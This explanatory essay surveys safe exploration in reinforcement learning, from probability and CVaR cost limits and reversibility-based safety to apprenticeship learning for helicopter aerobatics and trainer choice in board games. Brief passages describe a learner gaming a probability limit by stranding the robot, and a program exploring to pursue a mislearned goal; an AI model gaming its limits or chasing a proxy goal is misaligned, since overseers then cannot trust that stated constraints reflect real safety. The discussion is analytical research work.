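The second robot is far better by this standard, with a 2.5% chance of any contact compared with 100% for the first. The first robot is better under *conditional value at risk* (CVaR), a measure from finance that averages the cost over only the worst cases. Over the worst 5% of attempts, the first robot averages 25 and the second averages 500. *Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a CVaR limit for this reason, and *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) suggests one for medical treatment, where rare but severe outcomes matter most. Which robot is safer depends on whether one long collision is worse than many short ones, and the designer has to make that judgment.

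Expected cost sometimes equals the probability of harm. If a wreck costs 1 and ends the attempt, the expected cost of the ledge trip and the chance of a wreck are both 0.096. *Safe Distributional Reinforcement Learning* (2021) treats the probability of a bad state as an expected cost in this way, and also requires every policy used during learning to be safe. More generally, Wachi and colleagues show that the chance of ever entering an unsafe state is at most the expected number of steps spent in unsafe states. Limiting that number therefore limits the chance, but it can be far too strict. If an attempt lasts 100 steps and a wreck adds a cost of 1 for every step spent at the foot of the cliff, the ledge trip has an expected cost of about 9.1, although the chance of a wreck is still 0.096.

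*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which covers humanoid and flying robots, uses this bound to turn a probability limit into an ordinary cost limit. An unsafe step costs 1 − δ/(T+1) and a safe one costs −δ/(T+1). If the average total is zero or less, the expected number of unsafe steps is at most δ, so the probability of entering an unsafe state is also at most δ. The guarantee is exact only if late steps count as much as early ones. Some policies that meet the probability limit still fail the cost limit.

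For exploration, the period that the limit covers may matter more than the formula. A 5% chance of a wreck per attempt becomes a 99.4% chance over 100 attempts. If the 5% limit covers all of training, the robot can take only five ledge steps in total. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) describes a limit over all of training as a "probability budget" that each step outside the known safe set uses up, which makes exploration conservative.

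### Keeping a way back

*Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes* (Moldovan and Abbeel, 2012) bases its definition of safety on how a novice learns to fly a model helicopter. The pilot lifts it barely off the ground, puts it down, and for a long time stays low enough to land safely by shutting it off. Standard exploration algorithms lack this caution because their guarantees assume *ergodicity*, meaning that some policy leads from any state to any other. Moldovan and Abbeel made the program preserve ergodicity instead of assuming it.

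The program explores from a home state s₀ with an outbound policy π_o. At a random time T the operator recalls it, and it switches to a return policy π_r. The outbound policy is δ-safe if there is a return policy for which

E_β[P(the program gets back to s₀ after following π_o until T and then π_r)] ≥ δ

Here β is the program's belief, a probability distribution over the transition models that might be true, and E_β averages over them. The program picks the δ-safe policy that maximizes expected reward plus a bonus for visiting poorly known states, as in R-max. The safety level δ is usually below 1 because some unlucky sequence of events can break almost any real system.

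The definition needs a belief because simpler definitions fail. Suppose the robot thinks there is a one-half probability that the door opens from the inside. Averaging the two models produces a door that opens on half of all tries, so ten tries would get the robot out 99.9% of the time, but its real chance is 50% however often it tries. Requiring a way back in each possible model isn't enough either, because the way back might be to the left in one model and upwards in the other, and the robot needs a single return policy that works without knowing which is true. A list of safe states also fails, because the ledge has the same five squares whether the robot crosses it once or twenty times, but its chance of surviving twenty crossings is only 37%.

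A belief also lets the program learn about places it hasn't visited. If the heights of neighbouring squares are related, it can use the height of one square to estimate the next, and can recognise a trap without entering it.

Finding out whether any δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in all cases. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is easier to check. They plan with the averaged model after all, but subtract a penalty wherever the possible models disagree:

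σ(s, a) = Σ E_β[min(0, P(s′|s, a) − P̄(s′|s, a))]

where the sum runs over the next states s′ and P̄ is the averaged probability. For the uncertain door, the penalty is −0.25 for "opens" and −0.25 for "stays shut", or −0.5 per try. The averaged model predicts two tries, so the estimated chance of return is 1 − 2 × 0.5 = 0. The true chance is 50%, so the estimate errs on the side of caution.

With this change, the program can solve the problem in two steps. It first computes the best return policy and, for every state, a guaranteed chance of getting home. Then it chooses the outbound policy that explores most while keeping that chance high enough. After each action, it updates its belief and plans again.

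Moldovan and Abbeel first tested this on grids of squares with heights from 1 to 5. The robot could drop any distance but climb only one level at a time, and it could see the heights of adjacent squares. A version of R-max without the safety condition jumped into pits and got stuck. The safe explorer delayed moves it might not be able to reverse until it had seen enough of the map to know the way back, and it uncovered more squares than R-max did in randomly generated grids. In one case, a step east had an 80% chance of being reversible. The robot refused the step at δ = 1 but took it at a lower setting. The method had estimated the risk of getting stuck at twice its true value.

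The larger test simulated a rover on a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, using height maps taken from orbit. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5. Moldovan and Abbeel measured how much 15,000 steps reduced the height map's entropy, or remaining uncertainty. The reduction was 7,680 at a safety level of 0.98, 12,660 at 0.90 and 35,975 at 0.70. Without the safety condition it was only 3,214, because the rover soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that used the averaged model to check that it could return, but without the penalty, did as badly even at 0.98. In this test, some caution therefore helped the rover explore, but raising the safety level reduced how much it learned. The comparison comes from a single area full of one-way slopes, and the unrestricted rover would not have got stuck on flat ground.

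### Where the definitions disagree

Here are three trips on the original grid, judged by three criteria: at most 25 expected ledge steps, at most a 5% chance of a wreck, and at least a 95% chance of getting home.

| Trip | Expected ledge steps | Chance of a wreck | Chance of getting home |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across the ledge and back | 9.6 (passes) | 9.6% (fails) | 90.4% (fails) |
| Across the ledge, staying there | 4.9 (passes) | 4.9% (passes) | 90.4% if recalled (fails) |
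| Through the one-way door | 0 (passes) | 0% (passes) | 0% (fails) |

The second trip meets the probability limit only because the robot never comes back. The limit therefore gives the program an incentive to strand the robot at the far end, where it is intact but useless.

The door produces the sharpest disagreement. Going through it harms nothing, but it fails the return test as badly as jumping off the cliff would. Ray and colleagues reject reversibility as a general definition because it rules out good irreversible actions along with bad ones. Delivering a parcel or cutting out a tumour would also fail the test. Conversely, a robot that knocks a person down and helps them up may have restored its starting state exactly and still have done harm.

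Irreversibility is more useful as a warning sign when nobody has listed the possible harms. Another of Leike and colleagues' gridworlds has a box in the robot's way. The visible reward has no term for the box, but the hidden score takes off points if the robot pushes it against a wall or into a corner, where the robot can't move it back. Both programs they tested ignored whether they could undo the push.

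In an earlier workshop version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel defined safety differently for each application. A robot crawling through earthquake rubble needs to be able to get back out. A chemical plant that experiments with its settings needs a minimum expected revenue to cover its costs during the experiments. A helicopter needs to stay within a range of speeds and angles that an experienced pilot has approved. This seems more sensible than using one definition for every case.

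### Accidental mistakes or something broader

After Safety Gym appeared, AI safety researchers Evan Hubinger and Rohin Shah disagreed about the field's goal. Shah argued that machine learning researchers already use "safe exploration" to mean that the agent doesn't make a mistake, even by accident, as when engineers want to train a self-driving car without a single collision. The engineers decide what counts as an accident and can use their own knowledge to prevent one, for example by having a person block dangerous actions. Shah also argued, on practical grounds, that safety researchers shouldn't give an established term a second meaning. He agreed that the definition makes little sense for very powerful systems, because it relies on an engineer who stands outside the whole system.

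Hubinger's post *Exploring safe exploration* argues that "accident" has no stable meaning in safe exploration. If an accident is any failure the engineer didn't intend, the term covers most of AI safety. If it is a failure the program didn't intend, the term applies only to programs with intentions, and helping them avoid such failures just makes them more capable. If it is anything that earns a low reward, the term includes every failure to cope with a new situation.

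Hubinger proposed a definition of safe exploration based on two kinds of exploration. A program may explore to get information that helps it in the same attempt, and ordinary training already rewards this. Designers have to deliberately add exploration that is meant to help in later attempts, and it can reduce the reward in the current one. On this view, safe exploration research tries to make this second kind less damaging.

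Shah asked for a situation that would count under one definition but not the other. Hubinger gave none, because he doubted that "accidental mistake" was a meaningful concept. One such situation in the grid is a robot that falls while crossing the ledge to look for today's goal. The robot was exploring within a single attempt, but an engineer would still call the fall an accident, and Safety Gym would still count the cost. Shah's definition therefore fits the existing measurements better.

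Hubinger's version highlights a problem that those measurements miss. Exploration can make a program better at pursuing the wrong goal without producing the data that would correct it. For example, if the goal square has always had a lamp on it, the robot may have learned to look for lamps. It then has a reason to explore new routes to lamps, but no reason to test whether an unlit goal square also earns the reward.

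Alex Ray, who worked on Safety Gym, doubted that either distinction would stay clear. He expected future programs to learn as people do, without separate attempts. He also expected a smooth range between accidents and acceptable behaviour, including robot arm movements that break nothing but wear the arm out faster.

### A learner that must try everything

Even with an agreed definition, there is a limit to what a learner without prior knowledge can achieve. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved a theorem about it with three ingredients:

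1. The program is guaranteed to become *asymptotically optimal* in every computable environment, meaning every world whose probabilities a computer could calculate. Its expected future reward must approach the best achievable from wherever it then is.
2. The real world contains no "heaven", a course of action that leads to almost the highest possible reward forever.
3. Destruction stays within reach. Some recognisable situation keeps recurring in which a fixed way of acting, followed for k steps, destroys the program with probability at least ε.

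The first requirement is weaker than it may look, because a wrecked robot that can no longer get any reward still meets it. The same is true of R-max's worst-case guarantee.

The main step of the proof is to show that the program must try everything over and over. Suppose it tries some way of acting n times in a recurring situation and then never again. Another computable world is identical to the real one up to that point, but there the next trial brings the highest reward forever. The program's data fit both worlds, so in the second it keeps passing up that reward. It therefore isn't asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the first requirement. One of the researchers wondered as a child whether he would be able to fly if he jumped from high enough. He never tested it, so he could never rule it out.

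If each trial is fatal with probability at least ε, the chance of surviving n trials is at most (1 − ε)ⁿ, which shrinks to zero as n grows. With ε = 0.01, it is below 1% after 500 trials. So, with probability 1, either the program is destroyed or the third condition stops holding and the program can no longer bring about its own destruction. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome incapacitation, reasoning that a person or an autopilot with no means of destroying itself must have lost most of its normal abilities.

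That word is too strong for some cases. If the robot goes through the one-way door before it tries the cliff, it can never reach the cliff, but it is undamaged. A fence would have the same effect. The word is more convincing for an advanced system in the open world, where removing every route to destruction would mean removing most of what the system can do.

The theorem also sets no time limit on when the fatal experiment happens. An agent can explore less and less often, so the experiment may come long after people have stopped using the agent. The "no heaven" condition matters less, because the known asymptotically optimal agents try everything whether or not it holds.

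The words "every computable environment" matter most here, because they require the program to allow for a world in which the next jump off the cliff leads to paradise, even though nothing suggests it. Designers who want the program to survive can rule out such worlds by building in prior knowledge, such as the fact that things fall.

Another option is to settle for a weaker goal than asymptotic optimality. AIXI, a theoretical agent that maximizes expected reward over all computable worlds, weighted by their prior probability, isn't asymptotically optimal and may stop exploring. In Cohen and colleagues' example, a safe action always earns 0.5. A risky one earns 0 until some unknown step and 1 from then on, but there is a 50% chance that it never changes. At the start, trying the risky action once has a value of 0.5875, against 0.5 for never trying it. After a failed attempt at step 100, the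 probability that the change will never come is 102/103, and another try has a value of less than 0.46. The agent then stops trying the risky action, which avoids further risk but may mean missing a large reward.

The remaining option is outside help. Cohen and colleagues designed an agent that explores only by letting a mentor choose its actions, and they proved that in the long run it does at least as well as the mentor. The mentor doesn't need to be an expert, but the designers must trust the mentor not to try the fatal action.

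## Helicopter flight: learning from a teacher instead of exploring

The pilot whose rotor head came apart in mid-air was exploring the edges of the *flight envelope*, the range of speeds, angles and loads within which an aircraft can fly safely. E³ does roughly the same thing automatically. In their 2005 paper, Abbeel and Ng set out to show that a learner doesn't need such flights if someone first demonstrates the task.

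Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010) explain in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* that no textbook model predicts how a particular helicopter will fly from its dimensions and specifications. At least part of the transition model therefore has to come from flight data.

### How earlier projects got their data

Two earlier projects had already kept most of the trial and error off the real aircraft. In 2001, Bagnell and Schneider achieved a sustained autonomous hover, described in *Autonomous Helicopter Control Using Reinforcement Learning Policy Search Methods*. Because many models fit a limited amount of flight data about equally well, they judged each candidate controller across a distribution of plausible models. A controller that flies well in many of these models is less likely to depend on a detail the data got wrong than one tuned to the single best-fitting model.

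Ng and colleagues developed a controller for inverted helicopter flight. A pilot flew for 391 seconds while a computer recorded the helicopter's states and the control inputs. The researchers fitted a model to this record, trained the controller by trial and error in a simulator based on the model, and then used the finished controller to fly the real helicopter. Stanford's project page dates the video of the helicopter hovering upside down to December 2003.

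In this approach, the pilot determines what data the program learns from. If the controller works in simulation but fails in the air, engineers commonly adjust the simulator, usually by hand, until it predicts the failure, and then try again. Abbeel and Ng turned this practice into an algorithm and analysed when it works.

### The algorithm

1. A teacher performs the task a number of times, N_T. The program records every state and action and averages the returns, which gives an estimate of how good the teacher is.
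2. The program fits a transition model to all the data so far. If there are finitely many states, it counts outcomes. For a continuous system such as a helicopter, it uses regression to predict the next state from features of the current state and the controls.
3. It computes a policy that is nearly optimal for this model.
4. It runs that policy several times on the real system and averages the returns.
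5. If the average is no more than α/2 below the teacher's, where α is the acceptable shortfall, it stops and keeps the policy. Otherwise it adds the failed flights to the data and goes back to step 2.

Every policy the program flies is its best attempt at the task given the data so far, so it never deliberately sends the helicopter somewhere unfamiliar. Abbeel and Ng also make the practical argument that a client who pays for each test would rather hear that the next one is a real attempt at the problem than another experiment.

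The program still explores by accident when its model is wrong. Suppose the model wrongly predicts that a steep tilt returns the helicopter to its target faster without losing height. The policy tilts steeply, the helicopter sinks, and the flight record provides the data the model lacked. The next model predicts the sinking, and the next policy tilts less. The program therefore collects data mostly about errors that affect the task.

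*Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control*, a blog post about the 2005 paper, points out that in a task like the combination lock, a novice could memorise the right sequence after seeing it demonstrated once and skip the long random search.

### Why the loop has to end

The proof relies on two facts. First, with enough demonstrations, the model is accurate for the states and actions that the teacher often visits, so by the simulation lemma it predicts the teacher's return correctly, even as other data come in. Second, the program can visit a badly modelled state-action pair only a limited number of times, because each visit adds a record and enough records make the estimate accurate.

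Now suppose a new policy scores well below the teacher. The program chose it because the model predicted it would be at least about as good as the teacher. The model's prediction for the teacher is accurate, so it must have overestimated the new policy. By the simulation lemma, this can happen only if the new policy reaches badly modelled pairs with appreciable probability. Running such a policy therefore tends to collect data on those pairs, which improves the model, and eventually no badly modelled pairs are left to cause another low score.

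If α = 1 and the teacher's true return is U, the model's estimate of that return is off by at most 1/8. The program's policy is within 1/8 of the best one in the model, so its value in the model is at least U − 1/4. The averages from real trials are off by at most 1/16 each, so a policy that fails the test in step 5 really earns less than U − 3/8, which is more than 1/8 below its value in the model. If an attempt has 10 steps and the largest reward per step is 1, such a policy must have at least a 1 in 160 chance per attempt of reaching a pair whose predicted probabilities are off by more than 1/1,600.

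By the theorem, with probability at least 1 − δ, the final policy's return is at most α below the teacher's. The numbers of demonstrations, test runs and rounds grow only polynomially with the size of the problem.

For continuous systems the first fact is harder to prove, because the program's own policies determine the later data, which are far from a random sample. Abbeel and Ng therefore consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses those data. Any set of model parameters that is inaccurate on the teacher's flights predicts them worse than the true parameters do, by a margin that grows with the number of demonstrations. The chance that the inaccurate parameters ever outperform the true ones on the adversary's data by enough to cancel that margin shrinks exponentially as the margin grows. Enough demonstrations therefore keep the model accurate for the teacher's flights, whatever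 data come later.

For finite problems, the paper gives an explicit number of demonstrations that is certain to be enough:

N_T ≥ (4096 |S|³ |A| H⁵ Rmax³ / α³) · ln(32 H² Rmax |S|³ |A| / (δα))

where |S| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions. Take a tiny problem with 10 states, 2 actions, 10 steps, Rmax = 1, α = 1 and δ = 0.05. The first factor is about 8.2 × 10¹¹ and the logarithm about 18.7, so the formula asks for about 1.5 × 10¹³ demonstrations. At ten steps a second, the teacher would have to fly for some 480,000 years. The corresponding limit on the number of rounds is about 8 trillion, with roughly 445,000 test runs in each.

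*An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* (Abbeel, Coates and colleagues, 2006) reports that the Stanford group needed at most three rounds in practice. The theorem explains why the method works but doesn't help in deciding how many demonstrations to record. Much of the difference between its bound and the number of rounds needed in practice probably comes from fitting only a few physical parameters, whereas the program in the finite-state proof learns every state-action pair separately.

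### What the guarantee leaves out

The theorem compares the final policy with the teacher, who may fly badly. If the teacher wobbles around the target, the program can stop as soon as its own policy wobbles about as much.

This is less of a limitation than it seems, because even bad demonstrations are enough if they visit good parts of the state space. The proof requires the first model to be accurate for at least one good policy, even if the teacher never followed it. For example, a pilot who can't hold a hover might keep overshooting the target from every side. Behavioural cloning would reproduce the overshooting. But together the flights record what the controls do at many positions and speeds around the target, so a model fitted to them can correctly evaluate a steady hover that nobody has flown.

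This is perhaps the paper's most useful remark for safe exploration, since a cautious pilot of modest skill is much easier to find than an expert. But the stopping rule would need a different target, because learning would otherwise end too early, once the return came close to a bad teacher's. Somebody also has to know roughly where the good parts of the state space are before anyone has solved the task, which is easy for hovering and harder for an aerobatic manoeuvre.

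The claim that the method is safer than E³ has weaker support than the theorem. Abbeel and Ng write that in practice exploitation policies "tend to be more benign". As evidence, they report that none of the many dozens they had used on their helicopter had ever deliberately jerked it back and forth as the pilot did before the crash. This is an observation about one project, and the proof neither depends on it nor implies it.

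There is also reason to expect exceptions, since a policy may look best only because the model is wrong. If the model underestimates the danger of a steep bank, the best policy according to the model may be to bank steeply. In their work the following year, Abbeel and colleagues found that their first controllers switched rapidly between low and high control values on the real helicopter and flew it poorly, so they added a penalty for changing the controls quickly. They also tried to infer the reward function from a pilot's flights, using a method that works through a series of candidates. The candidates were often unsafe to fly, and the researchers adjusted the reward by hand instead. The good record of exploitation policies may therefore be partly due to engineers who screened them before take-off.

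The theorem's most serious omission is that it doesn't limit crashes. It bounds the number of failed policies, but a failure can be anything from a sloppy hover to a wreck, and in the tiny example above the bound would permit trillions of either. The analysis treats a crash as an attempt with a low return and assumes the next attempt starts with an intact helicopter. In reality, somebody has to repair or replace the helicopter, and the flight may have yielded only a second or two of useful data.

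The Stanford flights had a safeguard that was not part of the algorithm. The computer's commands reached the helicopter only while a safety pilot held down a switch on the transmitter. When the pilot let go, the helicopter followed the pilot's stick movements instead.

### When no model is right

The theorem also assumes that some setting of the model's parameters describes the real system exactly. Abbeel and colleagues say this is "highly unlikely to hold true" for their helicopter. Their model leaves out the movement of the surrounding air, although the helicopter stirs up a lot of air. It also assumes that each control affects only one axis and that drag is proportional to speed, whereas most physical models make drag proportional to the square of speed.

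*Agnostic System Identification for Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2012) works out what can be guaranteed without assuming that one of the candidate models is exactly right. Without that assumption, the 2005 proof can no longer claim that later data won't make the model less accurate on the teacher's flights. More data make an exactly right model easier to identify, but if there isn't one, the fitted model is a compromise, influenced most by whichever kind of data is most plentiful. In the 2005 loop the teacher flies only in the first round. If every round adds the same amount of data, the teacher's share is 50% after two rounds and 2% after fifty. By then the model may predict badly in the states the teacher visited, and the program cannot determine that flying like the teacher would be better.

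To fix this, they take half of each round's new data from the current policy and half from a fixed source of exploration data, such as the teacher. They call the method DAgger, for "Dataset Aggregation", after an earlier algorithm for imitating an expert.

Their bounds use the coverage coefficient, with the exploration source in the place of the dataset. Let c(π) be the coefficient for policy π, ε the model's average prediction error on its training data, and K a factor that depends on the horizon and the range of possible costs. If the program learns from a single batch of exploration data, its policy π̂ can be worse than any comparison policy π′ by up to

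planning error + ½ [c(π̂) + c(π′)] · K · ε

With DAgger, the best policy found over all the rounds satisfies

planning error + c(π′) · K · ε

The term that disappears, c(π̂), measures how poorly the exploration data cover the program's final policy. Nobody knows that policy in advance, and the term can be infinite. DAgger doesn't need it because the program tests its own policies and corrects the model in the states they reach. The remaining term depends only on whether the exploration data cover some good policy. If DAgger still fails despite good planning and coverage, no model of the chosen type fits the combined data well, and the engineers know they need a richer type.

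The post *Apprenticeship Reinforcement Learning for Control* criticizes the 2005 algorithm for building an approximate policy on top of an approximate model, since learning methods should generally avoid approximating twice. In Ross and Bagnell's bounds, the two errors add rather than multiply, so approximating twice is tolerable if both errors are small. But the factor K grows roughly with the square of the effective horizon, so the model's error has to be very small over a long flight.

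Ross and Bagnell compared the methods on Abbeel and Ng's helicopter simulator, which has 21 state variables and 4 controls. The tasks were to hover, with and without a delay in the controls, and to fly a "nose-in funnel", in which the helicopter circles sideways with its nose pointing at the centre. The exploration data came from an expert controller, the same controller with random disturbances, or small random deviations from the desired path. Averaged over 20 repetitions, DAgger performed well with all three sources, while learning from a single batch performed well with only one in each hovering test. DAgger also eventually hovered better than the expert controller, which was designed without knowledge of the noise and the delay.

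The 2005 algorithm improved at first and then levelled off. Ross and Bagnell attribute this to the lack of expert data after the first round, which agrees with their analysis. DAgger would still risk a crash on a real helicopter, because half its data come from policies that nobody has flown before. In the simulated hovering tests, Ross and Bagnell ended any training flight that strayed too far from the hover, since a real helicopter would have needed rescuing at that point.

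### From hovering to aerobatics

The 2006 project used the 2005 loop for flips, rolls and two kinds of funnel. The first model was good enough for the flips and rolls, although its data came from only five minutes of upright flight. The funnels took two more rounds of the loop. In the tail-in funnel, the helicopter's position error averaged 1.5 metres over twelve circuits. Expert pilots can maintain that accuracy for one or two circuits.

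By 2010 the procedure for a new manoeuvre began with 20 minutes of general flight data, which the researchers could reuse for every manoeuvre. An expert then demonstrated the new one about ten times, and they kept the best five or so. Each demonstration was imperfect in a different way. The program treated them as distorted copies of one intended path, because simply averaging them would have produced a path the helicopter couldn't fly. It stretched and compressed them in time until they lined up, then estimated the path the expert had been aiming for. It also corrected the model separately for each part of the manoeuvre, because the general model had sometimes been wrong about vertical acceleration by as much as three times the force of gravity.

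With this method, Abbeel and colleagues could teach a helicopter a new manoeuvre in less than an hour. The average position error in the helicopter's first complete airshow was 3.29 metres, and adding data from the autonomous flights to the model reduced it to 1.75 metres. The expert agreed that the computer flew better than he had in his demonstrations, which is more than the theorem guarantees. Demonstrations of ordinary flips were also enough for the helicopter to learn "chaos", in which it flips repeatedly while spinning about its vertical axis.

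These projects involved more exploration than the 2005 paper suggests. For the flips and rolls, the pilot performed *frequency sweeps*, moving each control back and forth at a range of speeds. In the later 20-minute flights, the pilot made sudden step changes on each stick, because this reduced the data needed. A pilot trying only to hover well would not make these movements. They resemble the ones that destroyed the rotor head, but the earlier pilot had used the extremes of the controls, while a set of sweeps in the 2010 paper stayed within the normal operating range. In effect, the researchers left the exploring to a person who knew roughly how much the aircraft could take. Later algorithms, such as PI-SRL, which its designers tested on a simulated hovering helicopter, are designed to make small deviations of this kind automatically.

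Even moderate sweeps are too dangerous when a helicopter is landing without engine power. In this maneuver, called an *autorotation*, air flowing up through the falling helicopter's rotor keeps it turning, and the pilot uses the energy stored in the rotor to land softly. Large control movements slow the rotor and can make the helicopter impossible to control, so the most informative data are too dangerous to collect.

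The researchers learned most of their model of autorotation from data collected in ordinary flight. The model has seven equations. Six describe how the helicopter moves and turns, and in these the effect of each control is proportional to the rotor's speed. The pilot could therefore do large control sweeps while the engine held the rotor at about 1,700 revolutions per minute, and the equations would also apply at the slower rotor speeds of an unpowered descent. Only the seventh equation, for rotor speed, needed data from real autorotations. The pilot flew ten minutes of those, with small, gentle control movements.

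The helicopter then landed itself 25 times without engine power and without any damage. At 95% confidence, 25 successes in a row are compatible with a true damage rate of up to about 11%. Abbeel and colleagues offer no formal guarantee for their controllers. They point to the large number of successful flights, and remark that this is also the only "guarantee" anyone has for human pilots.

### Learned flight in 2025 and 2026

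Most recent work is on quadrotors, small aircraft with four rotors, and simulation has taken over much of the teacher's role. *Learning Agile Quadrotor Flight in the Real World* (Ren, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method as training a policy in simulation, either by imitating experts or by large-scale trial and error. Designers randomly vary the simulated physics so that the policy learns to cope with a range of aircraft and conditions. The policy then stays fixed during real flight, so exploration and the crashes it causes are confined to the simulator.

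How well this transfers to real aircraft depends on the simulator. In *Simultaneous learning of state-to-state minimum-time planning and control* (2025), a policy trained with random variations in mass, inertia and gravity reached its target points outdoors in both test runs, although the aircraft lost height at the start. The flights were gentle, at no more than 2.5 metres per second. *Adaptive Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that controllers trained in an idealised simulation often fail catastrophically on real hardware. It uses a very small set of real flight data to correct the remaining errors.

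Some teams keep the dangerous part of a task virtual even when the aircraft is real. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real quadcopter chased an opponent that existed only on a computer on the ground, so a successful catch caused no damage. *Autonomous fixed-wing interception using reinforcement learning* (2026) reports similar tests with a small aeroplane. Its simulator left a gap in the training because each attempt ended when the aeroplane reached its target. In the air, the aeroplane passed through the virtual target and kept flying. In three of six flights against a stationary target, it then made an aggressive manoeuvre to bring the target back into view.

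In 2023, Jayarathne, Paternain and Mishra, in *Safe residual reinforcement learning for helicopter aerial refueling*, studied how a full-size helicopter, the Black Hawk, could connect to a tanker aircraft's fuel hose. Crashes during training were unavoidable and the detailed simulator was slow, so they trained the policy on a simplified one. The policy only adds limited corrections to a conventional controller, and training constrains the probability of leaving a safe set. In the detailed simulator, it came within 0.25 metres of the hose on average, 24% closer than the conventional controller alone. These tests did not use a real helicopter.

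Ren and colleagues returned to learning during flight, with a method that resembles the 2005 loop. Their quadrotor starts with a cautious policy, trained within seconds on a simple physical model. The program learns a correction to the model from the latest flight data. It then improves the policy in short simulated flights that start from the real aircraft's most recent states, so the model's errors have little time to build up. The quadrotor flies with the new policy, and the cycle repeats.

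They also added something that the 2005 algorithm lacks, a control on how quickly the task gets harder. The quadrotor follows a fixed path, and a single number, a, stretches or compresses the time it has to do so. The program chooses a to minimise

λ₁ · a + λ₂ · Σ Ψ(E(a) − E_max)

where E(a) is the predicted distance from the planned path at each moment, E_max is the largest distance allowed, λ₁ and λ₂ are weights, and Ψ is close to zero for negative values and rises steadily for positive ones. While the quadrotor follows the path accurately, the first term dominates and the program speeds up the task. As the predicted error approaches the limit, the second term takes over and slows it down.

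In about 100 seconds of flight, the top speed on a straight course rose from 2.0 to 7.3 metres per second. The researchers also clipped the propellers and added a 60-gram load to the 192-gram aircraft. The quadrotor followed its path badly at first, but a single update of the model removed most of the error, and the program then increased the speed to a new maximum, lower than before. In a simulated wind, the full method reached 6.8 metres per second, while a version without the learned correction got no faster than 4.7, because better predictions allowed faster flight within the same error limit.

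The limit does not guarantee safety. It applies to the error that the model predicts, it is enforced by a penalty, so the program can exceed it, and it gives no information about the probability of a crash. The experiments also relied on a motion-capture system that gave the program the quadrotor's exact position, which would not be available on most outdoor flights. Ren and colleagues point out that the program learns its corrections only from stable flight, so the model remains poor near the edges of what the aircraft can do, a weakness the method shares with the 2005 loop. They suggest that a future version should probe those uncertain regions while keeping the aircraft stable.

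## Learning a game from expert opponents

A helicopter pilot can fly whatever manoeuvre the model lacks data on, but a program learning a board game has less control over its data because its opponent makes half the moves. A bad move can at worst lose the game, but games against an expert are scarce, and a beginner who moves at random usually loses before reaching an instructive position. If the expert never makes a mistake, the learner also sees only the narrow part of the game that follows from perfect moves.

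A learner that trains only against an expert can see very little of a game. In lose tic-tac-toe, whoever gets three in a row loses. The first player can always avoid losing by taking the centre and then answering each move with the square directly opposite. Against a trainer that always goes first and plays this way, the learner can face only 61 different positions on its turn, out of the 2,097 that the second player can face in the full game. It will never meet the other 97%, however long it trains, so the coverage coefficient of these data is infinite for a policy that has to face other opponents.

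### Epstein's trainers

In 1994, Epstein, in *Toward an Ideal Trainer*, tested how the choice of opponent affects what a program learns. Her program, Hoyle, learned two-player board games by playing them. She used three games, including tic-tac-toe and lose tic-tac-toe, and four kinds of training:

- games against a perfect player
- games against a fallible player, which chose a random move at a fixed rate e and otherwise played perfectly
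- self-play, in which Hoyle was its own opponent
- "lesson and practice" training, which alternated games against an expert with games Hoyle played on its own

Epstein ran each kind of training five times, then tested Hoyle against opponents of four different strengths.

After Hoyle had drawn ten straight games of lose tic-tac-toe with the perfect trainer, the best possible result against a perfect player, it still lost 12% of its contests with an expert that sometimes erred. The expert's mistakes presumably led to positions that had never come up in training. The ten draws had measured only how well Hoyle played in the positions the trainer allowed, so they could not show that it had nothing left to learn.

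One possible fix is to make the trainer err on purpose. If a trainer makes four moves a game and picks 10% of them at random, about a third of the games will contain at least one random choice. If it picks 50% at random, the share rises to 94%. But more noise wasn't better at tic-tac-toe, where the only simple trainer that prepared Hoyle well enough to pass Epstein's test was the one that moved at random 10% of the time (e = 10).

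Noise in the trainer's play broadens the learner's experience, but the learner may copy the trainer's blunders. If it wins because of one, it may credit its own mediocre moves. Random errors also don't cover positions systematically, so one run may include an important position and the next may miss it. Epstein called variety from random choice "unreliable preparation". Robotics researchers face a similar choice when they add noise to a demonstrator's actions in control tasks, though they can limit the size of each disturbance more easily.

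Self-play needs no expert, but a program that directs its own training may overlook important situations. If Hoyle doesn't identify a move as strong, it won't play that move as either side, so it never learns how to counter it.

Lesson and practice training combined the two sources. In one version, Hoyle played two lesson games against the expert and then seven practice games, so it needed the expert for only 22% of its games. Epstein found this combination particularly effective. The lessons led to positions that arise in good play, and in the practice games Hoyle used what it already knew to explore variations on them. Ross and Bagnell's DAgger later mixed a teacher's flights with the learner's own in a similar way.

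Five runs is a small sample, and the games were small enough for a program to play perfectly. A learner with less built-in knowledge than Hoyle might also get less from practice. But the result for the perfect trainer doesn't depend much on these details, since any learner will have the same gaps if its teacher plays only the best lines.

### When exploring kills the player

In Pommerman, a benchmark based on the video game Bomberman, random play is usually fatal. Four players start in the corners of an 11-by-11 board full of obstacles. At each step, a player moves one square, stays put or places a bomb. The bomb explodes ten steps later and kills anyone its flames reach, including the player who placed it. *Pommerman* (2018) points out that placing bombs is highly correlated with losing, although winning requires using them well. A learner that explores at random therefore gathers strong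 evidence that it should never place a bomb.

Gao, Kartal and colleagues (2019), in *On Hard Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the danger. Suppose a player has just placed its only bomb and then picks at random, for nine steps, among staying still and moving in the four directions. There are 5⁹ possible sequences, or about 1.95 million, all equally likely. On an open board, the number that end on a given square follows from the numbers one step earlier:

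N(p, t) = N(p, t−1) + Σ N(q, t−1)

where p is the square, t is the number of steps taken, and the sum runs over the neighbouring squares q. Obstacles change the count slightly, because a blocked move leaves the player where it was, and a player that has stepped off its bomb can't step back on. Adding up the counts for the squares in the flames and dividing by 5⁹ gives the chance of death.

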